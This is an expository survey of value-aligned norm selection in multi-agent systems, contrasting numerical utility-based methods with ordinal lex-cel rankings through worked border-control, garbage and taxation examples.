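# Value orderings in place of numerical weights for building norm systems

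## Norms, values and the problem of choosing between norm systems

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, whether computer programs, robots or people, that act independently in a shared environment. These agents easily interfere with each other, and a designer can coordinate them with norms, as human societies do. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action under a stated condition. A norm system is a set of norms enacted together, such as the entry rules at a border or the moderation rules of an online community.

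A designer often has more candidate norms than can be in force together, because some contradict each other and others repeat each other. Public authorities face the same problem when they invite citizens to propose rules, as Reykjavik, Madrid and Barcelona were doing when *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) addressed it. The choice also depends on moral values, so two designers with the same list of border rules will choose differently if one cares most about safety and the other about free movement. Value-aligned norm selection is the task of picking, from the candidates, the norm system that best serves a society's moral values.

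Norms can also arise without anyone selecting them from a list. In bottom-up norm emergence, agents form rules for the situations they encounter, and useful rules spread through the population. In top-down norm synthesis, a designer or an algorithm produces the norms, for instance after observing agents' behaviour and the outcomes of their interactions. The doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) reviews both approaches and the goals researchers had pursued with them: avoiding conflicts between norms, keeping norms few and simple, leaving agents as much freedom as possible, and ensuring that no agent gains by deviating. Alignment with moral values was a recent addition to these goals in 2021. Norm selection starts after a person or program has supplied the candidate norms, and decides which of them to enact.

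### What a norm consists of

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) represents a norm as a pair ⟨φ, θ(ρ, a)⟩. The precondition φ describes the state of affairs in which the norm applies, ρ is the role of the agents who must comply, and a is the action the norm regulates. The operator θ is an obligation (Obl), permission (Per) or prohibition (Prh). For example, ⟨∅, Obl(all, show_passport)⟩ obliges everybody to show a passport in all circumstances, because its precondition is empty. Replacing "all" with "foreigner" limits the obligation to foreigners.

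Researchers have not settled on one definition of a norm. Serramia Amoros includes the condition in the action, so that "throw the garbage aside when no other agent is near" counts as a single action, while the 2018 paper leaves the condition out. This difference matters little for choosing between norm systems, since the choice depends mainly on how whole norms relate to each other and to values.

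### The border example and its norm net

The 2020 paper's running example is a country that must decide on the rules for its airport borders. The example has seven candidate norms and two values.

| Norm | Content | Value promoted |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | permits everyone to cross the border freely | free movement |
| n2 | obliges everyone to show an ID | safety |
| n3 | obliges everyone to show a passport | safety |
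| n4 | obliges everyone to pass a security check | safety |
| n5 | obliges everyone to fill in a customs form | safety |
| n6 | obliges foreign travellers to fill in a customs form | safety |
| n7 | obliges local travellers to fill in a customs form | safety |

A norm net consists of the candidate norms and three relations between them. Two norms are exclusive when they cannot be in force at once. Norm n1 is exclusive with each of the other six because people cannot cross a border freely if they must first meet a requirement. Exclusivity is symmetric but not transitive. For example, n2 and n4 are both exclusive with n1, but a border can have both an ID check and a security check.

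Two norms are substitutable when either can replace the other, as with n2 and n3, which require alternative travel documents. Under the definitions in the 2018 paper, this relation is transitive, so if a norm about driving licences could replace n3, it could also replace n2.

The remaining relation is generalisation. Norm n5 is more general than n6 and n7 because it requires the same form from a wider group. The relation holds only between a norm and its direct successors. A norm's ancestors are all the norms one or more steps above it.

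With these relations Serramia and colleagues define which norm systems are fit to enact. A norm system is sound when it contains no conflicting and no redundant norms, which comes down to four requirements on a set Ω of norms:

- no two norms in Ω are exclusive;
- no two norms in Ω are substitutable;
- no norm in Ω has one of its ancestors in Ω;
- if a norm has more than one direct successor, Ω does not contain all of them.

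The last requirement rules out enacting n6 and n7 together, because between them they oblige both foreigners and locals to fill in the form, which is equivalent to n5. This requirement makes sense only if the direct successors of a general norm together cover every case that the general norm covers, so a designer has to draw the norm net with some care. For example, if the only direct successors of n5 were a norm requiring children to fill in the form and another requiring pensioners to do so, the definition would still forbid enacting both, even though together they would not apply to most travellers.

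Seven norms give 2⁷ = 128 possible norm systems, counting the empty one, and 25 of these are sound. One is {n1}, since n1 cannot be combined with any other norm. The other 24 come from choosing at most one of the two document norms (three options), including the security check or not (two options), and choosing at most one of the three form norms (four options). Only seven of the sound systems would become unsound if any further norm were added: {n1} and the six that combine a document norm, the security check and a form norm, such as {n2, n4, n5}.

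### Values, promotion and demotion

Moral values are principles that a society holds to be worth pursuing, such as safety, equality or civility. A value system ⟨V, ⪰⟩ is a set V of such values with a preference order ⪰ over them. The order is needed because societies that recognise much the same values still give them different priorities. To support this, Serramia Amoros cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of attitudes across cultures.

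A norm promotes the values it serves and demotes the values it harms. The thesis explains this through actions, which can be good or bad to perform, and good or bad to leave undone, with respect to a given value. If performing an action is good, a norm that obliges or permits it promotes the value, and a norm that prohibits it demotes the value. In one example, an agent finds garbage blocking the way to work. A norm that permits the agent to throw the garbage aside promotes timeliness and demotes civility, because the garbage may hit somebody. A norm that obliges the agent to carry it to a bin demotes timeliness and promotes civility. A norm that prohibits hurting others while throwing promotes timeliness, since the agent can still throw the garbage aside when nobody is near, and does not affect civility, because the path stays dirty.

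The 2020 paper requires much less information: the decision maker states only whether each norm promotes each value. The paper leaves demotion to future work. As a result, although a passport check in the border example plainly hinders free movement, the model represents that harm only through the exclusivity between n1 and n3.

Serramia and colleagues also impose two consistency conditions on these statements. A general norm must promote every value that its more specific versions promote, so n5 must promote safety if n6 does. Exclusive norms may not promote any value in common. This second condition is strong, since a duty to drive on the left and a duty to drive on the right exclude each other but both serve road safety. A designer could keep such a pair in the norm net only by recording the two norms as substitutes, which also prevents them from being enacted together. Finally, Serramia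 and colleagues assume that every norm promotes at least one value and that at least one norm promotes each value, because any other norm or value would be irrelevant to the choice.

### Three kinds of order

The kind of order a value system contains determines what it can express. All of these orders are transitive, meaning that if safety is at least as preferred as free movement, and free movement is at least as preferred as privacy, then safety is at least as preferred as privacy. They differ in whether they allow ties and whether they can leave two values unranked relative to each other.

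A linear order compares every pair of items and has no ties. An example is safety first, free movement second, privacy third.

A ranking, or total preorder, also compares every pair but allows ties. A society might put safety first and be indifferent between free movement and privacy. Tied items form an equivalence class, so this ranking has two classes, {safety} above {free movement, privacy}.

A partial order may leave some pairs of values unranked. For example, safety might rank above both free movement and privacy, with no ranking between those two.

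Tied values differ from uncompared values in what can be inferred from them. Suppose privacy is preferred to punctuality. If free movement is tied with privacy, then free movement is also preferred to punctuality, but if free movement and privacy are uncompared, nothing follows about free movement and punctuality. In the 2018 paper, Serramia and colleagues distinguished the two cases and allowed both in what they called a partial order, though the stricter definition in the thesis allows uncompared values but not ties. In 2020 they moved to rankings, arguing that a ranking is the least restrictive order that compares every pair of values. Serramia Amoros adds that with uncompared values the method would have to rely on arbitrary assumptions about how they relate. However, a ranking requires the decision maker to compare every pair, including pairs on which the society may have no settled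 view.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

All three kinds of order carry ordinal information, which shows which of two items is preferred but not by how much. Cardinal information also includes the size of the difference. Suppose one official scores safety at 2 and free movement at 1, and another scores them at 100 and 1. Both rank safety first, so their scores give the same ordinal information but very different cardinal information. If scores are added, three norms that each serve free movement outweigh a single norm for safety on the first official's scale (3 against 2) but not on the second's (3 against 100).

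Norm selection can use numbers in two places. In the value system, a weight for each value can replace an ordering of the values. In the link between norms and values, a degree of promotion can replace a plain yes or no. For example, in the quantitative part of the thesis, carrying the garbage to a bin scores 1 for civility, and throwing it aside after checking that nobody is near scores 0.8. A decision maker needs a reason to choose 0.8 rather than 0.6. Serramia and colleagues doubt that people usually have one, and argue that turning qualitative judgements into numbers makes errors and biases more likely.

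### The selection problem

The decision maker has a norm net, a value system and a record of which norms promote which values, and must choose which sound norm system to enact. Formally, the solution is a sound norm system Ω* that is at least as preferred as every other sound norm system. Serramia and colleagues start from the principle that the more preferred the values a norm system promotes, the more preferred the system is. They also assume that every candidate norm is beneficial, so adding one never makes a system worse if the result is still sound.

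The decision maker has an order over values but needs an order over sets of norms. In the border example, the value system contains only one comparison, whether free movement ranks above, below or level with safety, and the decision maker must use it to choose among 25 sound norm systems. If the country ranks free movement first, {n1} has one norm that serves the higher value, while {n2, n4, n5} has three that serve the lower. The principle favours more preferred values, and the assumption about beneficial norms favours larger systems, but neither determines how many safety norms, if any, would make up for the loss of n1. One approach gives values and norms numerical scores and adds them up. The other uses only the order over values and derives a ranking of the norms from it with lex-cel, a rule that ranks single items by how often they appear in the best-ranked groups.

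## The case for scoring norms with numbers

To decide whether three safety norms should outweigh one norm for free movement, a designer needs to know how much each norm does for each value and how much more one value matters than the other. An order over values gives neither amount, and this is the starting point of the argument for numerical methods. Degrees of −0.1 and −1 can distinguish a passport check, which hinders travel slightly, from a closed border, which stops it. A yes-or-no judgement of whether each norm hinders travel would treat the two alike. Because degrees can be negative, the harm a norm does to free movement can be subtracted from the good it does for safety. A common scale also lets a designer trade one value against another, or against money. Once every norm has a single score, finding the best norm system becomes an ordinary optimisation problem, which existing software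 can solve.

### From an order of values to a score for a norm system

The earliest version of the additive method needs only an order from the decision maker. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, start from a linear order over the values and a list of the values that each norm promotes. A rule then produces the numbers. Each value gets a utility of one more than the summed utilities of all the values below it:

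u(vᵢ) = 1 + u(vᵢ₊₁) + u(vᵢ₊₂) + … + u(vₘ)

Here v₁ is the most preferred value and vₘ the least preferred. The least preferred value gets a utility of 1, the next 2, then 4, then 8, so each value's utility is exactly one more than the combined utility of all the lower ones. The utility of a norm is the sum of the utilities of the values it promotes, and the utility of a norm system is the sum of the utilities of its norms. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that adding a norm, or replacing one with a norm of higher utility, always improves a norm system.

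In the border example, a country that ranks free movement above safety gives free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. The system {n1} scores 2, while {n2, n4, n5}, with its three safety checks, scores 3 and is chosen, even though it does nothing for free movement. Critics object that many minor norms can outweigh a major one in this way. A defender of the method can answer that the calculation is incomplete because it ignores the three checks' effect on free movement.

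Serramia and colleagues filled that gap in 2018 by giving every pair of norm and value a degree of support between −1 and 1. A degree of 1 means the norm totally promotes the value, −1 means it totally demotes it, and 0 means it does not affect it. The utility of a norm is now its degree of support for each value multiplied by that value's utility, summed over all values. The following calculation, with utilities of 2 and 1, shows a large effect on the border example. In the second and third rows, n1 has a degree of −1 for safety.

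| Harm that each check does to free movement | Utility of n1 | Utility of each check | {n1} | {n2, n4, n5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm recorded for any norm | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total (−1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Slight (−0.2) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.8 |

Open borders score much higher than checks if the checks destroy free movement, but the checks score higher if they only slow travellers down. On the numerical view, the choice should change in this way, because the order of the two values is the same in all three rows and only the facts about the norms differ.

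The 2018 paper contains a slip on this point. Its border example is smaller, and in it free crossing does not conflict with a customs form for locals only or for visitors only. Serramia and colleagues assign total support and total harm, rank free movement first, and report that the solver returns free crossing with one of the two forms. With those degrees of support and harm, however, either form has negative utility, so free crossing alone scores higher. The 2017 version, which leaves out harm, does give the reported answer.

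The 2018 version also changed how an order becomes utilities, because it allowed tied and uncompared values. Each value now gets a random amount ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, plus the utilities of only those values immediately below it:

u(v) = ε + the sum of u(v′) over the values v′ immediately below v

A simulated coin toss first determines which tied value ranks higher. The random amounts make it very unlikely that two different sets of values have the same total, and they also determine which of two uncompared values counts for more.

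This detail can reverse a decision. For four values in a strict order, the 2017 rule gives weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, while the 2018 rule gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 if every random amount happens to be 1. A norm that promotes only the top value beats a norm that promotes the other three by 8 to 7 under the 2017 rule, but loses by 4 to 6 under the 2018 rule. Chance can also decide cases in which the decision maker has given a clear order. In the border example without harm, {n1} scores ε₁ + ε₂ and the three checks together score 3ε₂, so open borders win only if ε₁ is more than twice ε₂. With independent, uniform draws this happens one time in four, so two runs on identical inputs can recommend opposite border policies.

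### Handing the problem to a solver

Because utilities add up, the selection problem takes a form that standard optimisation software accepts. Each candidate norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which equals 1 if the norm is in the system and 0 if not. The conditions for a sound norm system become inequalities. The inequality xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 prevents the solver from choosing two exclusive norms, two substitutable norms, or a norm and one of its ancestors. The variables for a general norm's direct successors must sum to less than the number of those successors, so the solver cannot choose all of them. A budget adds an inequality that limits the total cost of the chosen norms.

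The solver then looks for the norm system Ω that maximises a weighted sum of three criteria:

w_r · R(Ω) + w_c · (1 − C(Ω)) + w_v · U(Ω)

R is representation power, which is higher when a norm system covers more of the candidates. A general norm can count as representing its more specific versions. C is the system's cost as a share of the budget, and U is its value utility as a share of the total for all candidates. The decision maker chooses the three weights, which add up to 1.

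Costs need not be financial. In one example that leaves values aside, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues set a budget of 5 and give free crossing a cost of 0, and the solver selects free crossing alone. They then raise its cost to 6 because unchecked borders may cause political trouble with neighbouring countries, and the solver selects passport registration instead. A method that uses only an ordering of moral values would need another way to account for such costs.

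Finding the best norm system is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. Serramia and colleagues therefore tested a commercial solver, CPLEX, on an ordinary desktop processor. They first left values out and generated 27,000 artificial problems, 100 for each combination of three sizes (about 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms), ten generalisation structures, three levels of exclusivity and three budgets. Difficulty depended mainly on the ratio of generalisation relations to exclusivity relations. Solving times rose steeply as that ratio approached zero, because choosing a general norm eliminates all its specific versions at once, whereas exclusivity leaves the solver with more combinations to check. The budget's size made little difference.

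For the second round, they used the hardest structure, which had no generalisation, and added about one value for every 33 norms and a random preference order. They weighted representation, cost and values equally. The table gives some of the median solving times in seconds.

| How norms relate to values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values in the problem | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199.39 |
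| Random | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227.27 |
| 80% of norms support the most preferred values | 1.68 | 6.28 | 221.99 |
| 20% of norms support the most preferred values | 1.67 | 6.37 | 190.91 |

Including values added at most 14% to the median time, and in the last row it shortened the time for the largest problems, since the solver could discard the many norms with low utility. The additive method can clearly handle problems the size of Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for citizen participation in lawmaking that had collected 1,411 proposals over 11 consultations by November 2017. The experiments are weaker evidence for the method's other advantages. Serramia and colleagues set every degree of support to 1, so they did not test intermediate degrees or harm. They also measured only speed, not whether people would endorse the norm systems that the solver chose.

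### Measuring a norm by the states it leads to

The additive method takes the degrees of support as given. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, criticise it for this and for not defining what a value is. On their consequentialist account, the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and define a value as a graded preference between states. For a given value, Prf(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s. Someone who values equality between men and women, for example, prefers a state in which both receive the same pay.

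A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, payday takes a worker to a state with a full salary more in the bank, and a 20% income tax changes this to four-fifths of a salary. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over all the steps that agents can take once the norm is in force:

alignment = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

A path is a sequence of steps. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample of paths. For simplicity, they treat all steps as equally likely.

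Sierra and colleagues tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each gain 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, and a lone defector gains 9 while the other player gets nothing. The candidate norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. One measure of equality is the gap between the players' accumulated gains, divided by the larger of the two, and a step is good if it reduces this gap. They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. Whenever one player always made the same move and the other moved at random, the progressive tax was best aligned with equality, and the flat tax tied with no tax. The tie makes sense because a flat tax shrinks both players' gains by the same proportion, leaving the relative gap unchanged.

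The result changes with the definition of the value. Sierra and colleagues also include an agent that cares only about its own gain. If that agent always cooperates, having no tax ranks first and the progressive tax ranks last. The numbers therefore depend on how the designer defines equality, but the designer has to state that definition to use the method, so others can dispute it.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the model for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, and applies it to a self-driving car. The norm "always drive slow" has an alignment of 0 with safety, because the car is safe at the start and stays safe, while "drive fast when safe" has about −0.22. The safer norm ranks higher, as it should, but because alignment measures change, a norm that only preserves a good situation scores 0.

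### Searching for the best version of a norm

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score a society's final state rather than the steps leading to it. For each value, the designer writes a function that grades any state from −1 to 1, and a norm system's alignment is the expected grade of the final state. Their norms are templates with adjustable parameters, such as tax rates, and an algorithm searches for the parameters that give the highest alignment. Each norm governs a different aspect of the society, so no two are mutually exclusive.

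Montes and Sierra simulate 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100, of whom 10 always try to evade tax. Four norms set the tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, the share of the common fund that each fifth receives back, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half), and the fine. They define equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. They define fairness as 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. They search for good parameters with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates found so far, and evaluate each candidate on 500 simulated runs of ten rounds.

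| Parameters | Alignment with equality | Alignment with fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that leaves wealth unchanged | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Best found for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best found for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best found for whichever value scores lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The last two columns show the trade-off that best illustrates the numerical position. Moving from the second row to the fourth lowers equality by 0.21 and raises fairness by 1.02. Many designers would accept that exchange even if they cared more about equality, but they couldn't work it out from an ordering of the two values.

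The trade-off does depend on the chosen measures. Fairness, as measured here, rises whenever evaders become poor, whatever the reason. Montes and Sierra report that the parameters for fairness worked partly through very uneven redistribution and also impoverished many law-abiding agents. A designer who saw this would presumably write a different fairness function and run the search again, which is what Montes and Sierra intend their analysis to be used for.

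The main tool for scoring each norm is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the credit for a joint result among the members of a team. Here the team is the set of four norms. A norm's Shapley value is the average change in alignment when it joins, taken over every order in which the norms could be added one at a time. Until a norm joins, its parameters stay at the baseline, which has no taxes, no detection, no fines and equal shares of the fund for every fifth. The Shapley values add up to the total improvement in alignment over the baseline.

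For equality, the total improvement is 0.61, of which tax collection accounts for 0.50, detection for 0.07, redistribution for 0.03 and fines for 0.01. For fairness, it is 1.52, and detection (0.46), redistribution (0.45) and fines (0.42) each contribute more than twice as much as collection (0.19). Redistribution matters for equality despite its low figure. The baseline already returns the fund in equal shares, so adding tax collection is enough to move money from rich to poor, and the effect of both collecting and returning the money is attributed to collection.

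### Deriving degrees of promotion from judgements of actions

Consequences are only available to a designer who can simulate the society. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive the degrees instead from moral judgements of actions, by which Serramia Amoros also explains promotion and demotion. For each value, the decision maker scores performing an action (α⁺) and skipping it (α⁻) on a scale from −1 to 1. An action cannot be good both to perform and to skip, or bad both to perform and to skip. The degree to which a norm promotes the value then follows from the type of norm:

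- obligation: (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- permission: λ(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- prohibition: −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

The decision maker chooses λ between 0 and 1, and a low λ favours obligations over permissions. An obligation gets the full degree of 1 only if the action is entirely good to perform and entirely bad to skip. If the action is admirable but skipping it is no fault, the degree is at most one half. The formulas also prevent some contradictions, such as recording that obliging an action and prohibiting it both promote the same value. A decision maker who enters the degree for each norm separately can make this mistake.

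To score whole norm systems, Serramia and colleagues return to the 2017 rule for utilities, now calling the utilities relevance and allowing ties in the rankings. In the garbage example, they rank civility (relevance 2) above timeliness (relevance 1) and set λ = 1. The three candidate norms exclude or duplicate each other, so only one can be in force.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
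| Obligation to clean up garbage in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Obligation to clean up all garbage in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Permission to kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first norm scores highest because it achieves most of the civility with half the delay. A small change in the inputs would alter the result. If the decision maker judged cleaning up everything at −0.7 for timeliness and skipping it at 0.7, instead of −1 and 1, the first two norms would tie. The method thus replaces one request for numbers with another, and exact degrees remain difficult to elicit. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and call their approach "inherently utilitarian".

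They also show how surveys could supply the judgements. They used the 2017 European Values Study to compare Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic on two values, religion and permissiveness, and on whether to permit or prohibit two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce. The relevance of religion was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives (31% in Sweden, 72% in Albania and 22% in the Czech Republic), and the relevance of permissiveness was the remaining share. To judge the two actions with respect to religion, they averaged religious respondents' answers to a question about homosexual parents and another about divorce. They used the other respondents' average answers for the judgements with respect to permissiveness.

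The method recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Permission to adopt scored 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and −0.62 in Albania. Serramia and colleagues point out that a value ordering would have missed much of the difference between the countries. Swedes and Czechs both ranked permissiveness first, yet religious Swedes judged adoption favourably (0.44) and religious Czechs slightly unfavourably (−0.09).

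The case study calculates scores for adoption by multiplying each group's average answer by that group's share of the respondents and adding the results. This sum equals the average answer of all respondents, so each country's score is its mean opinion on homosexual parents, and the division into two values does not affect it.

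## The case for ranking norms by ordered values

A border official may be certain that free movement matters more than safety and that a passport check serves safety, but be unable to put a number on how much the check serves it. The later additive methods require that number. In 2020, Serramia and colleagues proposed a method that ranks norm systems using only an order over the values and a yes or no for each pair of norm and value, indicating whether the norm serves the value.

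Serramia and colleagues also object to value utilities because they depend on a formula that the designer picks. Serramia Amoros adds that summing utilities favours quantity over quality. When the additive method chooses three safety checks over free crossing, even though the official ranked free movement first, Serramia and colleagues think the choice contradicts that ranking.

In the thesis, Serramia Amoros recommends the quantitative method when the decision maker can measure how norms affect values, and the qualitative method when they cannot.

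### Three steps from values to norm systems

The method starts by turning the order of the values into an order of sets of norms. Let N(v) be the set of all norms that promote the value v. Then:

if v ⪰ v′, then N(v) ⪰ N(v′)

With free movement first, this puts {n1} above {n2, n3, n4, n5, n6, n7}. The official said that free movement matters more than safety. Ranking one norm for free movement above six norms for safety is a further moral judgement, which the official never made. Someone can accept the order of the values and still think that six safety norms should outweigh one norm for free movement.

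The second step uses lex-cel to get from sets of norms to single norms. Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti had introduced lex-cel in 2019 in social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences into joint decisions. It infers the merit of individuals from a ranking of groups. Suppose a manager has ranked all the teams that three workers x, y and z could form, from best to worst: {x, y, z}, {x}, {y, z}, {x, y}, {y}, {x, z}, {z}. Lex-cel gives each worker a profile vector, which counts the worker's appearances at each place in the ranking:

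μ(x) = (c₁, c₂, …, cₘ), where cᵢ is the number of groups in the i-th equivalence class that contain x

| Worker | Profile vector |
|---|---|
| x | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| y | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| z | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) |

Lex-cel then compares the vectors lexicographically. A vector c ranks above c′ if cᵢ > c′ᵢ at the first place i where they differ, and later places have no effect. Worker x ranks above y because of the second place, and y ranks above z because of the fourth.

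Lex-cel requires a ranking of all possible groups, but the first step ranks only two of the 128 norm systems in the border example. Serramia and colleagues put the other 126 together in one class at the bottom. They justify this by noting that, under lex-cel, changes within the lowest class cannot overturn a strict preference between two items. A simple count also shows that the bottom class can never decide between two norms. Each norm belongs to exactly 64 of the 128 systems, so two norms with the same earlier entries in their profiles must also have the same last entry. With free movement ranked first, n1 has the profile (1, 0, 63) and each of the other six norms has (0, 1, 63), so n1 ranks first and the others tie.

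The third step, anti-lex-cel, goes the other way, from a ranking of single norms to a ranking of norm systems. Let Ξ₁ be the class of the most preferred norms, Ξ₂ the next class, and so on down to Ξᵣ. The profile of a norm system Ω counts how many of its norms come from each class:

η(Ω) = (|Ω ∩ Ξ₁|, |Ω ∩ Ξ₂|, …, |Ω ∩ Ξᵣ|)

Anti-lex-cel also compares these vectors lexicographically. The system with more norms from the top class ranks higher, and if the two systems have equally many, the comparison moves to the next class. Serramia and colleagues support the rule with axioms, including one that requires a single norm to outrank any collection of less preferred ones.

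Less preferred values still count when systems tie on the more preferred ones. In a small example from the 2020 paper, n1 promotes the more preferred of two values, n2 and n3 promote the other, and n1 and n2 are mutually exclusive. The best sound system is {n1, n3}, with the profile (1, 1). It ranks above {n1}, with (1, 0), and above {n2, n3}, with (0, 2).

The decision maker then enacts the highest-ranked sound norm system. For long lists of norms, Serramia and colleagues provide an equivalent integer program, so nobody has to write out the whole ranking.

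### The border example under three value orders

The table gives the profiles of four norm systems from the border example under each order of the two values. The second system is unsound because n1 excludes the two checks, and it appears only to show how the ranking works.

| | Free movement first | Safety first | Values tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of n1 | (1, 0, 63) | (0, 1, 63) | (1, 63) |
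| Profile of each other norm | (0, 1, 63) | (1, 0, 63) | (1, 63) |
| η of {n1} | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1) |
| η of {n1, n2, n4}, not sound | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3) |
| η of {n2, n4, n5} | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (3) |
| η of {n2, n4, n6} | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (3) |

If free movement ranks first, every system that contains n1 ranks above every system that lacks it. The only sound system that contains n1 is {n1}, so the method selects it and the border opens. Adding more candidate safety norms would not change this.

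With safety first, the best sound systems contain three safety norms. The 2020 paper names two such systems, {n2, n4, n5} and {n3, n4, n5}, which differ only in whether travellers show an ID or a passport. But under the paper's definition of soundness, n6 or n7 can replace n5 without changing the profile (3, 0), so six systems tie for first place. Requiring a customs form only from foreigners ranks equal to requiring one from everybody, because n5 and n6 each count as one safety norm. A designer who wants to separate them needs another criterion, such as the representation power in the 2018 method, which can favour general norms.

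Counting norms can even favour narrower rules. Suppose the direct successors of n5 were three separate duties to fill in the form, for citizens, for residents and for visitors, and a sound system could contain any two of them but not all three. Two of them would add 2 to the safety count, while n5 would add only 1. The method would therefore require two groups to fill in the form and exempt the third, even though n5 covers everybody and safety is the top value. Adding up equal utilities would have the same weakness, because it also counts norms.

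When the two values tie, all seven norms fall into one class and only the size of a system matters. The same six systems win, and the country gets the same border as when safety ranks first. Free movement loses because the candidates happen to include six norms for safety and one for free movement. So the objection that summing weights favors larger sets of norms also applies to the ordinal method, within each class of tied norms.

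### When two values have the same norms

The method has a more serious problem in its first step, which ranks sets of norms without recording which values they came from. Suppose the country adds a third value, hospitality, below safety, and n1 is the only norm that promotes it. The set for hospitality is then {n1}, the same as the set for free movement. Because free movement ranks above safety, {n1} must rank at least as high as the set of safety norms. Because safety ranks above hospitality, the set of safety norms must also rank at least as high as {n1}, so the two sets tie.

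All seven norms then have the profile (1, 63), and the method selects three safety checks, whereas before the change it selected open borders. Free crossing lost only because it was given a further, minor merit. Whenever two unequally ranked values have the same norms, the sets for all the values between them are tied as well. The 2020 paper neither discusses such cases nor includes any in its examples.

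This step can also lose information when values are tied. If three values are tied, and only norm A promotes the first two while only norm B promotes the third, the first two values yield a single set. A and B then have equal profiles, although A promotes twice as many values.

Even where nothing collapses, the last step can reverse a ranking produced by the first. Suppose the candidate norms are a duty to staff more inspection lanes, which binds the authorities and promotes both free movement and safety, and a security check, which promotes only safety. If free movement ranks above safety, the first step places the set {lanes} above {lanes, check}. The final ranking places {lanes, check} higher because it scores (1, 1) and {lanes} scores (1, 0). This final ranking is sensible, given the assumption that every candidate norm is beneficial. The first step's ranking is best read as an intermediate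 calculation, since taken literally it would mean that adding a useful norm makes a system worse.

### Counting the promoted values directly

Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, drop the ranking of sets and count the values that each norm promotes. Let f(n) be the set of values that norm n promotes, and let Ψ₁, …, Ψₖ be the equivalence classes of values, from most to least preferred. The profile of a norm becomes:

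μ(n) = (|f(n) ∩ Ψ₁|, |f(n) ∩ Ψ₂|, …, |f(n) ∩ Ψₖ|)

This avoids the failures above. In the example with hospitality, n1 has the profile (1, 0, 1) and each safety norm has (0, 1, 0), so n1 ranks first again. The 2021 definitions also let exclusive norms promote the same value, which was previously forbidden, so a designer can include both a duty to drive on the left and a duty to drive on the right.

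The opening example in the 2021 paper has four norms and three values. Value v1 ranks first, and v2 and v3 tie below it.

| Norm | Values promoted | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | v1, v2, v3 | (1, 2) |
| n2 | v1 | (1, 0) |
| n3 | v2 | (0, 1) |
| n4 | v3 | (0, 1) |

Norms n1 and n2 both promote the top value, so their order depends on how many values each promotes in the second class, and n1 ranks higher. A norm that promoted v1 and v2 but not v3 would have (1, 1) and rank between them. A norm that promoted v2 and v3 but not v1 would have (0, 2) and rank above n3 and n4 but below n2. It would still rank below n2 if the second class had twenty values and it promoted them all.

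The norms therefore rank n1 first, then n2, then n3 and n4 tied. Anti-lex-cel gives {n1, n2} the profile (1, 1, 0) and {n3, n4} the profile (0, 0, 2), so {n1, n2} ranks higher. {n1, n2, n3} has the profile (1, 1, 1) and ranks higher still.

The grouping of values into norms also matters. The systems {n1} and {n2, n3, n4} each promote all three values once, but {n1} ranks higher, with (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 2), because it contains the best single norm. This can work against the top value. If a budget allows either n1 or ten cheaper norms that each promote only v1, the ten norms promote the top value ten times and n1 only once, but n1 ranks higher because it also promotes two lesser values. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that a norm system is better the more preferred the values it promotes. The rule applies that principle to one norm at a time, and then ranks highest the system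 with the best individual norms.

### The dominant set selection problem

Serramia and colleagues intend this emphasis on the best individual items, which they call element excellence. They treat norm selection as one case of the dominant set selection problem, in which a decision maker must choose a set of things but has preferences only over the features of those things. The problem has five inputs:

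- a set of elements, such as the candidate norms;
- a set of features, such as the values;
- a ranking of the features;
- a function that assigns each element its features;
- a test of whether a set of elements is feasible, such as the test of soundness.

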